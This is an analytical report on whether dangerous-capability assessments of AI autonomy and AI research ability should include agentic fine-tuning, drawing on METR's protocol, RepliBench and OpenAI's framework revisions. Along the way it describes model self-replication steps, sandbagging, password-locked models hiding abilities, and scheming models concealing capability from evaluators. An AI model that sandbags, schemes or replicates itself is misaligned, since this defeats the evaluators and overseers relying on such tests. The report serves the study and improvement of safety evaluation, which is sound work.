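# Should assessments of AI autonomy and AI research ability include agentic fine-tuning?

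## What these assessments measure and what agentic fine-tuning does

AI developers, independent evaluators and government institutes test new AI models for abilities that could make them dangerous. Some tests concern autonomy: whether a model with a computer and a goal can work for hours or days without help, copy itself to other machines and keep running there, or do the research that produces better AI. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, how closely to guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and which safeguards to build first.

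A model's score depends a good deal on how the tester sets it up. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, by methods that range from rewriting the instructions to training the model further. Agentic fine-tuning, one of the more expensive methods, trains a finished model further to make it a better agent, one that pursues a goal over many steps using tools. One view is that assessments should always include it, because an attacker or a later developer might fine-tune the model this way. Another is that testers should assess the model as released and add a safety margin to allow for improvements nobody tried. A third is that the answer depends on whether anyone else could retrain the model.

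### What the tests ask of a model

An autonomy evaluation gives a model tools, typically a command line on a virtual computer, and a task that takes a skilled person a known amount of time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an example protocol in 2024 with tasks that take a person from one minute to 256 hours. One of the longer tasks, which takes a person between 16 and 64 hours, is to find possible duplicate transactions in payment data, converting currencies at historical rates and handling every time zone correctly. The task is harmless, but it is a proxy for a general ability to complete long tasks, which an agent would also need for harmful work. METR explicitly included among the risks the case where a human steals the model's weights and then prompts or fine-tunes it to do harm.

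METR's scoring shows how much elicitation can matter. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by human time, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the level below. The tester averages the success rate within each level and adds the averages to get a number L. The model's "horizon" in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60.

One of METR's illustrative profiles has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the rest. That gives an L of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Because L is an exponent, adding half a point to it doubles the horizon. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points on each of five levels adds half a point.

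A replication evaluation tests whether a model could obtain money, computers and copies of its own weights, and keep itself running without human help. Evaluators don't want to run that test for real, so they break it into parts. RepliBench, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and persisting there. In one task the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require of new customers, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The leading models did best on the early stages and struggled with the later ones. All the tasks are simplified, and a model replicating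 for real would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

An AI research evaluation tests how well a model does the engineering and research that improves AI models. METR's RE-Bench has seven machine-learning tasks, each of which takes a human engineer several hours. In one, "Finetune GPT-2 for QA", the model has to train a small, old language model to answer questions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a typical use of the benchmark. Google left out that task and one other because they need internet access, and ran the remaining five with a scaffold from METR, a program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. Google ran 24 attempts at each task, limited each attempt to two hours, and on most tasks estimated the best score that 16 attempts would yield. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled its predecessors' scores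 on two of the tasks, but its aggregate score stayed well below the level that would have worried Google.

A newer kind of AI research assessment examines the developer's own work. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Fine-tuning matters less to such a study because it observes models in the form their developer already uses.

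### From a score to a decision

These scores matter because companies have tied promises to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which draws on twelve companies' policies, defines a capability threshold as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model reaches Google's first threshold for automating AI research if it could fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

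No benchmark measures that directly, so the tester runs the tasks and combines the results into a score. In METR's protocol, the tester then adjusts the score for whatever could raise it later before comparing it with the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below the real threshold, to give warning before a model crosses the real one between two assessments. The company also adds a safety margin to account for the limits of its evaluations and threat modelling. Where it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it applies safeguards accordingly. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model.

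"Cannot rule out" refers to an upper estimate of what the model could do if somebody got the best out of it, while a test run gives a lower estimate. If the agent finds the duplicate transactions, it has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have misunderstood the instructions, lost a file because of a scaffold error, or refused the task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's report on its members' practices, lists refusal and sandbagging (a model performing below its ability on a test) among the things that can be mistaken for lack of skill. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI and offensive hacking, argues that a developer should therefore publish its result as a lower bound and disclose how it elicited the performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, describes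 a capability claim without those conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Running the test more times narrows the confidence interval, but the interval reflects only chance variation under one setup, and a better setup can produce a score far outside it.

The lower estimate can also be wrong, because a model may have memorised a solution or found a shortcut. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had taken an unintended route on two of the eleven hard hacking challenges it solved, and counted those two only after experts had read the transcripts. METR warns that a tester who wrongly dismisses failures as spurious will overestimate the model's ability. So a success counts as proof only once someone has checked it, and the threshold decision still needs an upper estimate.

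### How agentic fine-tuning works

There are two main routes, and developers often combine them.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. For an agent the examples are trajectories: complete records of an attempt, with the agent's reasoning, its actions and what came back from the tools. A developer collects many tasks with an automatic check, such as a broken program with tests that pass once the bug is gone. It lets the model try each task repeatedly, throws away the attempts that fail the check, and trains on the rest. Write h for everything in the record up to some moment and a for the action that came next. Training changes the weights θ so as to lower

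−Σ log p_θ(a | h),

summed over all the actions in the kept trajectories. In words, the model becomes more likely to do in each situation what the successful attempts did. The improved model can then generate a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) review a simple version of this loop. Models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and researchers fine-tuned on the correct ones, using about 0.04% of the computation of the original training. Puzzle solutions are much shorter than agent trajectories, but generating, checking and training work the same way. If the model never succeeds at a task, the loop produces no successful trajectories to train on, and the developer must get them from people or a stronger model.

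The second route is reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt tasks in an environment with tools, rewards the attempts that succeed, and adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward. Suppose a model tries one task eight times and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, giving +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure, then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The model therefore learns from failures too, but if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training on long tasks also takes a lot of computation, since each attempt may run for hours and yields only one reward.

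Other kinds of elicitation don't change the model's weights. Suppose the model gives up on the payment data after its first error message. A better prompt would include an instruction to investigate errors and carry on. Better scaffolding might give the model a file for notes, or run five copies of it and pick the best answer. After agentic fine-tuning, the model may carry on without the instruction, because the training has changed what it does by default.

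Anti-refusal training also changes the model's weights, but it aims to reveal existing skill rather than add to it. For example, METR's task suite includes building a phishing site, and a model that refuses will score zero on that task however good it is at making websites. Agentic fine-tuning, by contrast, aims to improve performance on tasks the model was already willing to attempt.

### The elicitation gap

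How much could more of this work add? The question has no answer until someone states a budget. Let B be an amount of further effort, in money, staff, time and computation. Then

gap(B) = best score reachable with effort B − measured score.

The gap cannot be negative, because anyone who spends the effort can still use the original setup, and it never shrinks as B grows. The numbers below are invented, with a measured score of 40 and a capability threshold of 60.

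| Further effort B | Best score reachable | gap(B) | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | No |
| One week on prompts and scaffold | 46 | 6 | No |
| One month and $100,000, with supervised fine-tuning | 55 | 15 | No |
| Six months and $5 million, with reinforcement learning | 67 | 27 | Yes |

In this example, a safety margin of 15 points would be sound if the people to worry about have a month and $100,000, but badly wrong if they have the resources in the last row. In a real assessment, the evaluator knows only the results for the rows it paid to test and has to estimate the others.

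Real budgets vary as widely as the invented ones. METR designed its protocol to take under a month and cost less than $2 million. If a developer's own team worked for a month without success, METR regarded that as moderately good evidence that others would need a large effort to do much better. It noted that this evidence could mislead if the team had missed a simple trick, or if general progress in building agents later made the same improvement easy. Because of such progress, gap(B) can grow after the test while B stays fixed.

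Davidson and colleagues also estimate that the computing for fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the computing for the original training. They cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 1% of that is $500,000. These figures exclude salaries. Their examples date from 2023 or earlier and mostly involve simpler skills than working alone for days.

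Assessors must decide whose fine-tuning budget to assume. Under one company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), elicitation includes fine-tuning, and assessors should extrapolate the effort to the resources of the actors in each threat scenario. The reviewers scored this at 75% and wanted specifics, including the computation spent on fine-tuning (B in this report). Google DeepMind accepts that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do, and that its evaluations must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect any other group to try significantly harder than Google, so there it may also consult its own record of how much its models speed up the work.

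The meaning of a measured score has also changed. When METR wrote its protocol, it could assume that a model was poorly equipped for long autonomous tasks, because developers had fine-tuned it to be a helpful assistant. Developers now train their models heavily as agents before release, though their public documents describe this training only in outline. Google listed tool-use data among the post-training material for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by that October every major general-purpose model went through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, which is related to training in tool environments but narrower. An evaluator who receives such a model is therefore measuring the product of extensive agentic fine-tuning by the developers, who have the most computation and the best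 data. The remaining dispute is over how much someone else could add with further fine-tuning, and whether the assessment has to find out by trying.

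## The case for fine-tuning models before assessing them

The argument for fine-tuning first is that someone who steals the model, or a determined customer, could train it further, so the developer needs to know how a better-trained version would score.

METR turned this argument into a procedure in March 2024, in guidelines that accompany its example protocol. It wanted evaluators to be able to estimate the score a model would reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" without doing all of the enhancement themselves.

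### METR's instruction and the reasons for it

METR says the evaluator should do "at least basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, and general agency", and ideally as much elicitation as possible. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and have some way of handling tasks too long for its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). If the evaluator has several versions of the model, they should use the one that performs best. As a check on the basic work, the model should be no worse than the previous generation at elementary things such as using its tools in the right format.

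METR gives three reasons for measuring an enhanced model. First, somebody may modify the model if the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them, or an employee has access to them. Second, even if outsiders can't access the weights, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve, and a widely deployed model will have many users trying different approaches. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

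Some of these reasons support fine-tuning better than others. The possibility that someone will modify the model supports it directly, and thieves aren't the only people who can do that. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers can fine-tune some closed models through the developer's own service. It reports that Google let customers fine-tune two of its Gemini 1.5 models with no restriction on the training data. Bowen and colleagues worry that customers will remove the refusals, so the example is good evidence that customers can modify models but weak evidence that anyone gets a more skilled agent by doing so.

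The argument that many users would eventually find useful tricks supports a thorough search for good prompts and scaffolds at least as well as it supports fine-tuning. A few weeks of training is only a rough substitute for those tricks.

Evaluators have a better reason to fine-tune a model if they suspect its developer of hiding what the model can do. If a developer has trained its model to give up whenever it sees payment data, an evaluator who fine-tunes the model on similar tasks may undo that training with little effort, while one who only rewrites the prompt may never discover it. METR suggests an optional check of this kind, in which the evaluator runs the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contains a password.

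### Sorting the failures

The agent will still fail at some tasks after the basic work. METR's main idea is that the evaluator can read those failures and judge which ones further training would easily remove. The evaluator improves the agent on a development set of tasks and then scores it on a separate test set. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's head contrasted this process with a benchmark, which is usually just a set of data without instructions for running the test properly.

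METR sorts the failures into three kinds.

Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small amount of training or a bug fix would remove them on almost any task. In one of METR's examples, the agent submits its answer without checking it, although it has plenty of its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write) left. Refusals on ethical grounds also count as spurious failures. The evaluator has to correct every spurious failure in the test by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the mistake and letting the agent continue, or counting the attempt as a success.

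Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator must make an honest effort to fix them through training or engineering on the development set, but any that occur in the test still count as failures.

Tradeoffs are failures with an easy fix that might hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it uses up its budget before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would help it finish, but would hurt on tasks where a small mistake ruins the result. The evaluator can either correct tradeoffs in the test as though they were spurious failures, or try to fix them beforehand on the development set and count any that remain as real failures.

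METR suggests identifying spurious failures by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct them, and whether they keep recurring in the same direction. The direction matters because a model that always underestimates a task's difficulty has a bad habit, while one that errs in both directions may be poor at judging difficulty.

The choice of correction can change the score substantially. For example, a hypothetical agent might succeed in 8 of 20 attempts, refuse in 4, run out of budget in 3 because it is too careful, and reason wrongly in 5.

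| What the evaluator does | Successes out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects nothing | 8 | 40% |
| Removes the refusals and reruns those 4 attempts, of which 2 succeed | 10 | 50% |
| Counts the 4 refusals as successes | 12 | 60% |
| Counts the refusals and the 3 over-careful attempts as successes | 15 | 75% |

METR's rules allow any of the last three, so the same agent could score 50% or 75%. Counting refusals as successes is easy and cautious, but it may overstate the agent's skill, since a model that refuses to build a phishing site might also be bad at building one. Evaluators must decide how to treat tradeoffs while they are still working on the development set, which leaves them less room to pick a convenient number afterwards. As further protection, a third party can read the transcripts to confirm that each remaining failure was treated properly, and METR regards it as evidence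 of gaming if dropping or rerunning attempts makes the score much lower.

The scheme is therefore less strict than a rule that evaluators must fine-tune until the model stops improving. An evaluator can do some basic training and correct the easy failures by hand. If fixing the five most important causes of failure only reveals new kinds of failure, the evaluator can stop work on the development set.

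METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation using this scheme, and had no experimental confirmation that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to training as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In its overview of these resources, METR also warned that the method could give too low a score if a limitation was easy to fix but never showed up as a specific failure.

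The definition of "real" failures looks like the weakest part. METR's list of them includes forgetting the goal and struggling to use information from earlier in the task. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might well reduce both, since an agent that forgets its goal earns no reward. If a few months of such training would remove these failures, an evaluator who leaves them uncorrected will report a score that is too low, even after following every step.

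### What the evaluator has to sign

METR asks evaluators to finish by writing a report and making two declarations. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning that they don't think another team could do much better on the test set. The second is that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover gains from further elicitation, computation and time.

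METR expected evaluators to vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. They don't have to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that does. The declaration's reliability therefore depends on how much the signers know about fine-tuning. A team that has never trained an agent could sign it in good faith and be badly wrong. To address this, METR proposes checking the declarations later, ideally by having a second team try to beat the score.

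### Training a version for the danger itself

METR's minimum is general training in following instructions and using tools, whatever danger is being assessed. Steven Adler, who wrote in Lawfare that he had led work on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, goes further in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). He argues that companies should test task-specific versions of their models, each trained to show how far someone could push the model on one dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon. He thinks a company that doesn't test these versions underestimates the risk.

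Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models before testing them, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. He thought all the leading companies should run these tests, and that a company unwilling or unable to run them could still make many smaller improvements.

For autonomy, the equivalent would be to train a model on the steps of replication, such as renting computers and passing identity checks, and then test it on new examples of those steps. METR warns against training a model on solutions to the test tasks, because the score would then partly measure memory.

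A commenter on Adler's post pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of release, because people keep fine-tuning it and building better scaffolds around it. Adler broadly agreed, but added that companies sometimes have versions specialised for a particular domain in-house, and don't seem to test those either. This is the hardest of his points to answer, because a company can object to the cost of training a dangerous specialised model purely for a test, but not if it has already trained one for its own purposes.

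Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, was harsher in a comment on the post. He recalled that when his team was starting to work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, his reaction was that all of it would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of the evaluations. He wrote that everyone had agreed and had said weaker methods would do for now. Almost three years later, he was surprised and a little sad that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm.

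Kokotajlo didn't explain how a weak test could be worse than no test, but one way is by giving false reassurance. A company with no results might guard a new model as though it were dangerous. The same company might relax its precautions after a low score, and if the score was low only because nobody had trained the model for the task, the test has done harm. This depends on how the company interprets the result. If an untuned model passes a hard test, the result is still a valid warning, and a company that treats a low score as a lower bound has lost nothing by running the test. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about evaluations in general, though it is right about those that companies use to clear models as safe.

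### OpenAI's promise and its revision

The promise that Adler praised comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI wanted its estimate of a model's risk before safeguards to reflect the "worst known case". It therefore promised to evaluate base models with carefully tailored prompts, as well as versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. It would repeat the tests often enough to catch any significant change, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. One of the four risk categories, model autonomy, included both autonomous replication and AI research. The promise therefore covered both abilities on paper, although "misuse" describes a human attacker better than a model acting on its own.

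The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, made fine-tuning conditional. Evaluations are meant to approximate what the adversary in each threat scenario could extract from the model OpenAI plans to deploy. Testers use the highest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Any further effort depends on how much access OpenAI expects the adversary to have, for example "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

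Under a smaller provision, letting customers fine-tune an existing model counts as a significant change, which can lead OpenAI to assess the model again. But under a footnote, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes from one already judged below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This exemption rests on the assumption that fine-tuning rarely adds enough capability to matter, which Adler and Kokotajlo doubt.

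The revision also changed which abilities OpenAI has to test. AI self-improvement remained one of the tracked categories, which OpenAI measures for every covered deployment. OpenAI moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to its research categories, saying their threat models were not yet mature enough. Once a company no longer has to test for replication at each release, whether to fine-tune the model first matters less. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly criticized this change and cited the newly published RepliBench as a sign that models were already close to replicating.

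Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. He also said he was happy overall to see the update, which OpenAI was not strictly obliged to make, and accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary.

The word "quietly" has some support. OpenAI describes the new wording in its change log as providing more detail on its approach to elicitation, and Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, after analysing which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages. A conditional clause about fine-tuning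 is a small part of that problem.

The practical loss is hard to estimate. If OpenAI had rarely kept the first promise, as Adler suspected, the revision mainly brought the document closer to the company's practice, though it also removed a standard that critics could hold the company to. OpenAI did act on the new clause when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. According to METR's (2025) review of the method, OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model up to the "High" level. That training covered biological, chemical and cyber risks but not AI self-improvement, so OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for the AI research evaluation even in a case where the clause clearly applied.

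The clause about expected access also leaves out people who steal the weights, the concern in METR's first reason. Developers don't expect theft, and OpenAI relies on security controls to prevent it. Relying on them is reasonable if they work against the people most likely to attempt theft, who may also be the people best able to fine-tune a stolen model.

OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, though it still uses the Preparedness Framework. In the new document's discussion of elicitation, OpenAI again treats any single round as a lower bound and adds safety margins, but does not mention fine-tuning. It also includes the ability to acquire resources against active countermeasures in a "loss of control" category, but calls the levels in that category exploratory except where they concern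 self-improvement.

### How much the argument proves

All of these arguments establish that the score of an untuned model can be too low. For the decision to be wrong, the score has to be too low by enough to matter. Write s for the measured score and T for the capability threshold, and let the budget B in gap(B) go on fine-tuning. Leaving out the fine-tuning hides a crossed threshold only if

s < T ≤ s + gap(B).

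If the threshold is 60 and the gap is 10, a model that scores 55 would cross the threshold with fine-tuning, so it would be dangerous to miss. A model that scores 30 would stay below the threshold even with fine-tuning, and one that scores 65 has already crossed it. METR's three reasons and Adler's argument make it likely that the gap is above zero, but they don't establish its size, and without that nobody can tell which models fine-tuning would push past the threshold. The case for fine-tuning is therefore much stronger for models near a threshold than for models in general.

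METR's own method also reduces the benefit of fine-tuning. An evaluator who corrects refusals, premature submissions and formatting errors by hand has already accounted for much of what light fine-tuning would fix. Any further gain from training has to come from the tradeoffs and the "real" failures, and how large that gain is remains an empirical question.

A model that its developer has already trained heavily as an agent probably meets METR's minimum without further fine-tuning. For such a model, a rule to always fine-tune has to mean something closer to Adler's proposal, which costs more and requires people who know how to train an agent for the specific danger being assessed.

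The fine-tuned score would not be an upper bound on the model's ability either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some ordinary reasons why training on examples might fail to bring out everything a model can do. For instance, a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, or it might need more examples than the evaluator has. Fine-tuning will usually narrow the gap between a model's score and its ability, but evaluators will still have to allow for what remains.

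The argument is strongest against evaluators who hope never to fine-tune. Anyone who adds a safety margin instead needs an estimate of how much fine-tuning would have improved the model, which can only come from someone who has fine-tuned comparable models and measured the difference. METR made an early attempt at this with GPT-4 agents, and thought that a team with access to the weights, or to a more flexible fine-tuning service, could probably do significantly better.

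## The case for testing the released model and adding a safety margin

Even a fine-tuned model's score needs some safety margin, so an evaluator could instead skip further training, test the model planned for release as well as possible, and add a larger margin.

A test of the released model can still be demanding if the evaluator writes good prompts, builds a good scaffold and uses the model's highest settings. The settings alone can raise its score a lot. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, with the same weights, solved 47.9% of a set of real software problems at low reasoning effort and 62.4% at high.

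The simplest argument for testing only the released model and adding a safety margin is cost. METR set a limit of $2 million per evaluation, including basic fine-tuning, partly because it assumed a developer might run ten evaluations a year. It thought that spending much more than $20 million a year could start to strain the smallest leading developers. Training a model for a specific danger costs more. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-equipped attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. Doing that for two dangerous abilities would add at least $2 million to an evaluation, doubling METR's budget. The largest developers could afford this, so for them the argument depends on fine-tuning being unlikely to change the decision.

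### OpenAI's reason for leaving out self-improvement

OpenAI made that case in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b. It judged the model to be below "High" in biology and hacking even after "malicious fine-tuning", its name for training a model as an attacker would. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave a one-sentence explanation for leaving out AI self-improvement, the category that covers AI research. They wrote that the model was not close to High in that category and that it was "unlikely that incremental fine-tuning would substantially increase these agentic capabilities".

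The argument depends on two claims in that sentence, that the distance T − s is large and that the training gain gap(B) is small. A model two points short of a threshold could cross it after a little training, and a model 30 points short could cross it if training added 40.

OpenAI described the same reasoning as a screening rule, under which it fine-tuned the model only in categories where it saw "a plausible chance" that an attacker could reach High. OpenAI also accepted in the model card that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain) should test a reasonable range of malicious modifications, including fine-tuning. By that standard, leaving out self-improvement was acceptable only if OpenAI was right that an attacker had no plausible chance of reaching High in that category.

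### How far gpt-oss was from the threshold

OpenAI's evidence about distance came from three tests of the released model. The first used 477 software problems from public code repositories. The second used changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's code. The model received the code from before each change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests checked its work. In the third, the model had to reproduce ten AI research papers from scratch.

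OpenAI's closed models o3 and o4-mini had the best scores on all three tests, although gpt-oss came within two percentage points of o4-mini on the employees' code changes. Wallace and colleagues wrote that existing leading models were "solidly below" High in self-improvement. Since gpt-oss did no better than those models, it was presumably below High too.

The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on whether the stronger models were rated correctly. If fine-tuning could have brought o3 close to High, scoring slightly below o3 would be less reassuring. It is also hard to measure the distance to High with scores on a set of software problems, because they don't translate directly into OpenAI's definition. Its framework places High at the level where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Even so,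 the claim was probably right about gpt-oss in August 2025, when the company's best models were still well short of that level.

The claim should not be extended to later models. Wallace and colleagues also used the phrase "solidly below" for hacking. Within a year, by August 2026, OpenAI had assessed models including GPT-5.6 Sol at High for hacking and could not rule out the "Critical" level for the next model. In the announcement reporting this, OpenAI also listed self-improvement among the capabilities that models had approached "at this level" since 2023, but that wording is too vague to count as a rating.

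OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by its own measurements, the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

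OpenAI did not say in the post whether any of its models had reached High in self-improvement. An intern who needs supervision sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer, but several interns working at once for each researcher might provide similar help. An assessor therefore now has to demonstrate how far OpenAI's leading models are from High. A developer releasing a much weaker open-weight model may still be able to make the 2025 argument, although Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

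### What developers have already drawn out

The claim that more training would add little rests on a more general argument. Developers earn money from agents that write code and use tools well, so they have put a great deal of reinforcement learning into tasks that a program can check, such as fixing a bug so that the tests pass. If a modest amount of extra training would make a model much better at those tasks, the developer has probably done it already. On this argument, the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 because developers now make the easy improvements before release. To improve the model much further, an outsider with less computing power and worse data would have to find something the developer missed.

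Wallace and colleagues expected further training of gpt-oss to bring targeted improvements and no dramatic shift in general ability, because the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of data. Their hacking experiment gave this some support, since the extra training barely changed the scores. Most of the remaining failures were general: the agent misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, or gave up too soon on a promising approach.

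Several of those failures would look easy to fix under METR's scheme, because an attentive person with no knowledge of hacking could see that the agent was giving up too soon. Yet they survived training that rewarded the agent for finishing, which suggests that such habits can be harder to remove than they look. This evidence is indirect for AI research, because OpenAI trained the model on hacking challenges. Training it on long research tasks might have taught it to manage its time better.

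The inefficiency of reinforcement learning also supports the view that outsiders would gain little. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model can learn only a thousandth to a millionth as much information per hour of reinforcement learning as per hour of pre-training, the original training on large amounts of text. Someone with a small budget therefore can't expect much from reinforcement learning, especially on long tasks.

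A richer group might, so the argument limits gap(B) only when B is small. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful trajectories is cheaper, but OpenAI tried a version of this for hacking and got almost no improvement.

The argument from developer training is weakest for messy tasks whose results are hard to check. For example, an agent might have to run a small online shop for a month, dealing with suppliers and unhappy customers. Developers can't use a hidden test to quickly check whether a given email was a good idea, and they have had less reason to train for such work than for programming. A model might be capable of much more in this kind of work than it shows.

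An assessor can add a safety margin by assuming that, with better elicitation, the model would do as well on messy tasks as on checkable tasks of similar difficulty. If a hypothetical model completes 70% of day-long programming tasks and 25% of day-long shop-keeping tasks, the assessor uses 70% for both. This estimate will often be cautious, because developers have trained models hardest on programming. But the assessor has to judge which tasks are equally difficult, and the estimate would be too low for any messy skill the model could learn to do better than programming.

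The exception matters more for some autonomy evaluations than for others. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, and developers train models to do both, although choosing which experiment to run is harder to check. Replication includes obtaining money, passing identity checks and avoiding notice. Developers' own training is less likely to have drawn out most of a model's ability at replication, so the case for skipping fine-tuning is stronger for the engineering parts of AI research.

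David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, expects today's elicitation methods to fail on sufficiently advanced systems, possibly gradually, so the gap could grow. A common reply is that a large gap would appear only if a model were scheming (deliberately hiding its abilities for its own ends), and that evaluators could probably catch it. Krueger is not convinced that scheming is all or nothing, or that the failures it causes would look different from ordinary ones.

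He made the argument tentatively, and it also counts against fine-tuned assessments, because fine-tuning is one of the methods that might stop working. If he is right, evaluators need a larger safety margin whether or not they fine-tune the model.

### How a margin changes the decision

In METR's protocol, the safety margin added to a model's score depends on what the developer plans to do next. A developer about to publish the weights has to allow for fine-tuning that other people might do, while one about to train a larger version has to allow for the gain from the extra computation.

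With a measured score s, a margin m and a threshold T, the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold if

s + m ≥ T.

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 30 against a threshold of 45, and the safety margin is based on gains that METR (2024) measured in an experiment with GPT-4 agents. Two of those gains were 8 and 26 points. Adding 8 points brings the score to 38, below the threshold, but adding 26 brings it to 56, above the threshold, so the two margins lead to opposite decisions.

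| Margin | Adjusted score | Treat the model as having reached 45? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 | No |
| 26 | 56 | Yes |

The model and the test are the same in both rows, so the decision depends only on whether the margin is at least 15. With either margin, a model that scores below 19 stays under the threshold and one that scores 37 or more reaches it. For scores in between, the developer needs to know which margin is right.

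Chance variation widens the band. METR recommends that a developer who wants to be 95% confident of staying below a threshold check that the whole 95% confidence interval lies below it. Suppose the interval around the score of 30 runs from 22 to 38. Adding even the smaller margin of 8 to the upper end gives 46, so the developer can no longer clear the model. It can run the tasks more times to narrow the interval, or treat the model as above the threshold.

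On METR's horizon scale, adding a margin of one level raises the illustrative model's horizon from 1.7 hours to nearly seven. This is a fair way to add a margin only if one level means about the same thing everywhere on the scale, which METR acknowledged it had not checked by experiment.

METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered a very conservative one: if the measured horizon is under an hour, the model is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer then scales it up fourfold. In 2024, a developer could use that threshold to clear a weak model without knowing the elicitation gap precisely. OpenAI's agents now complete research tasks that would take a person most of a day, though often with help, so the threshold is of little use for the leading models, and their developers need a measured safety margin.

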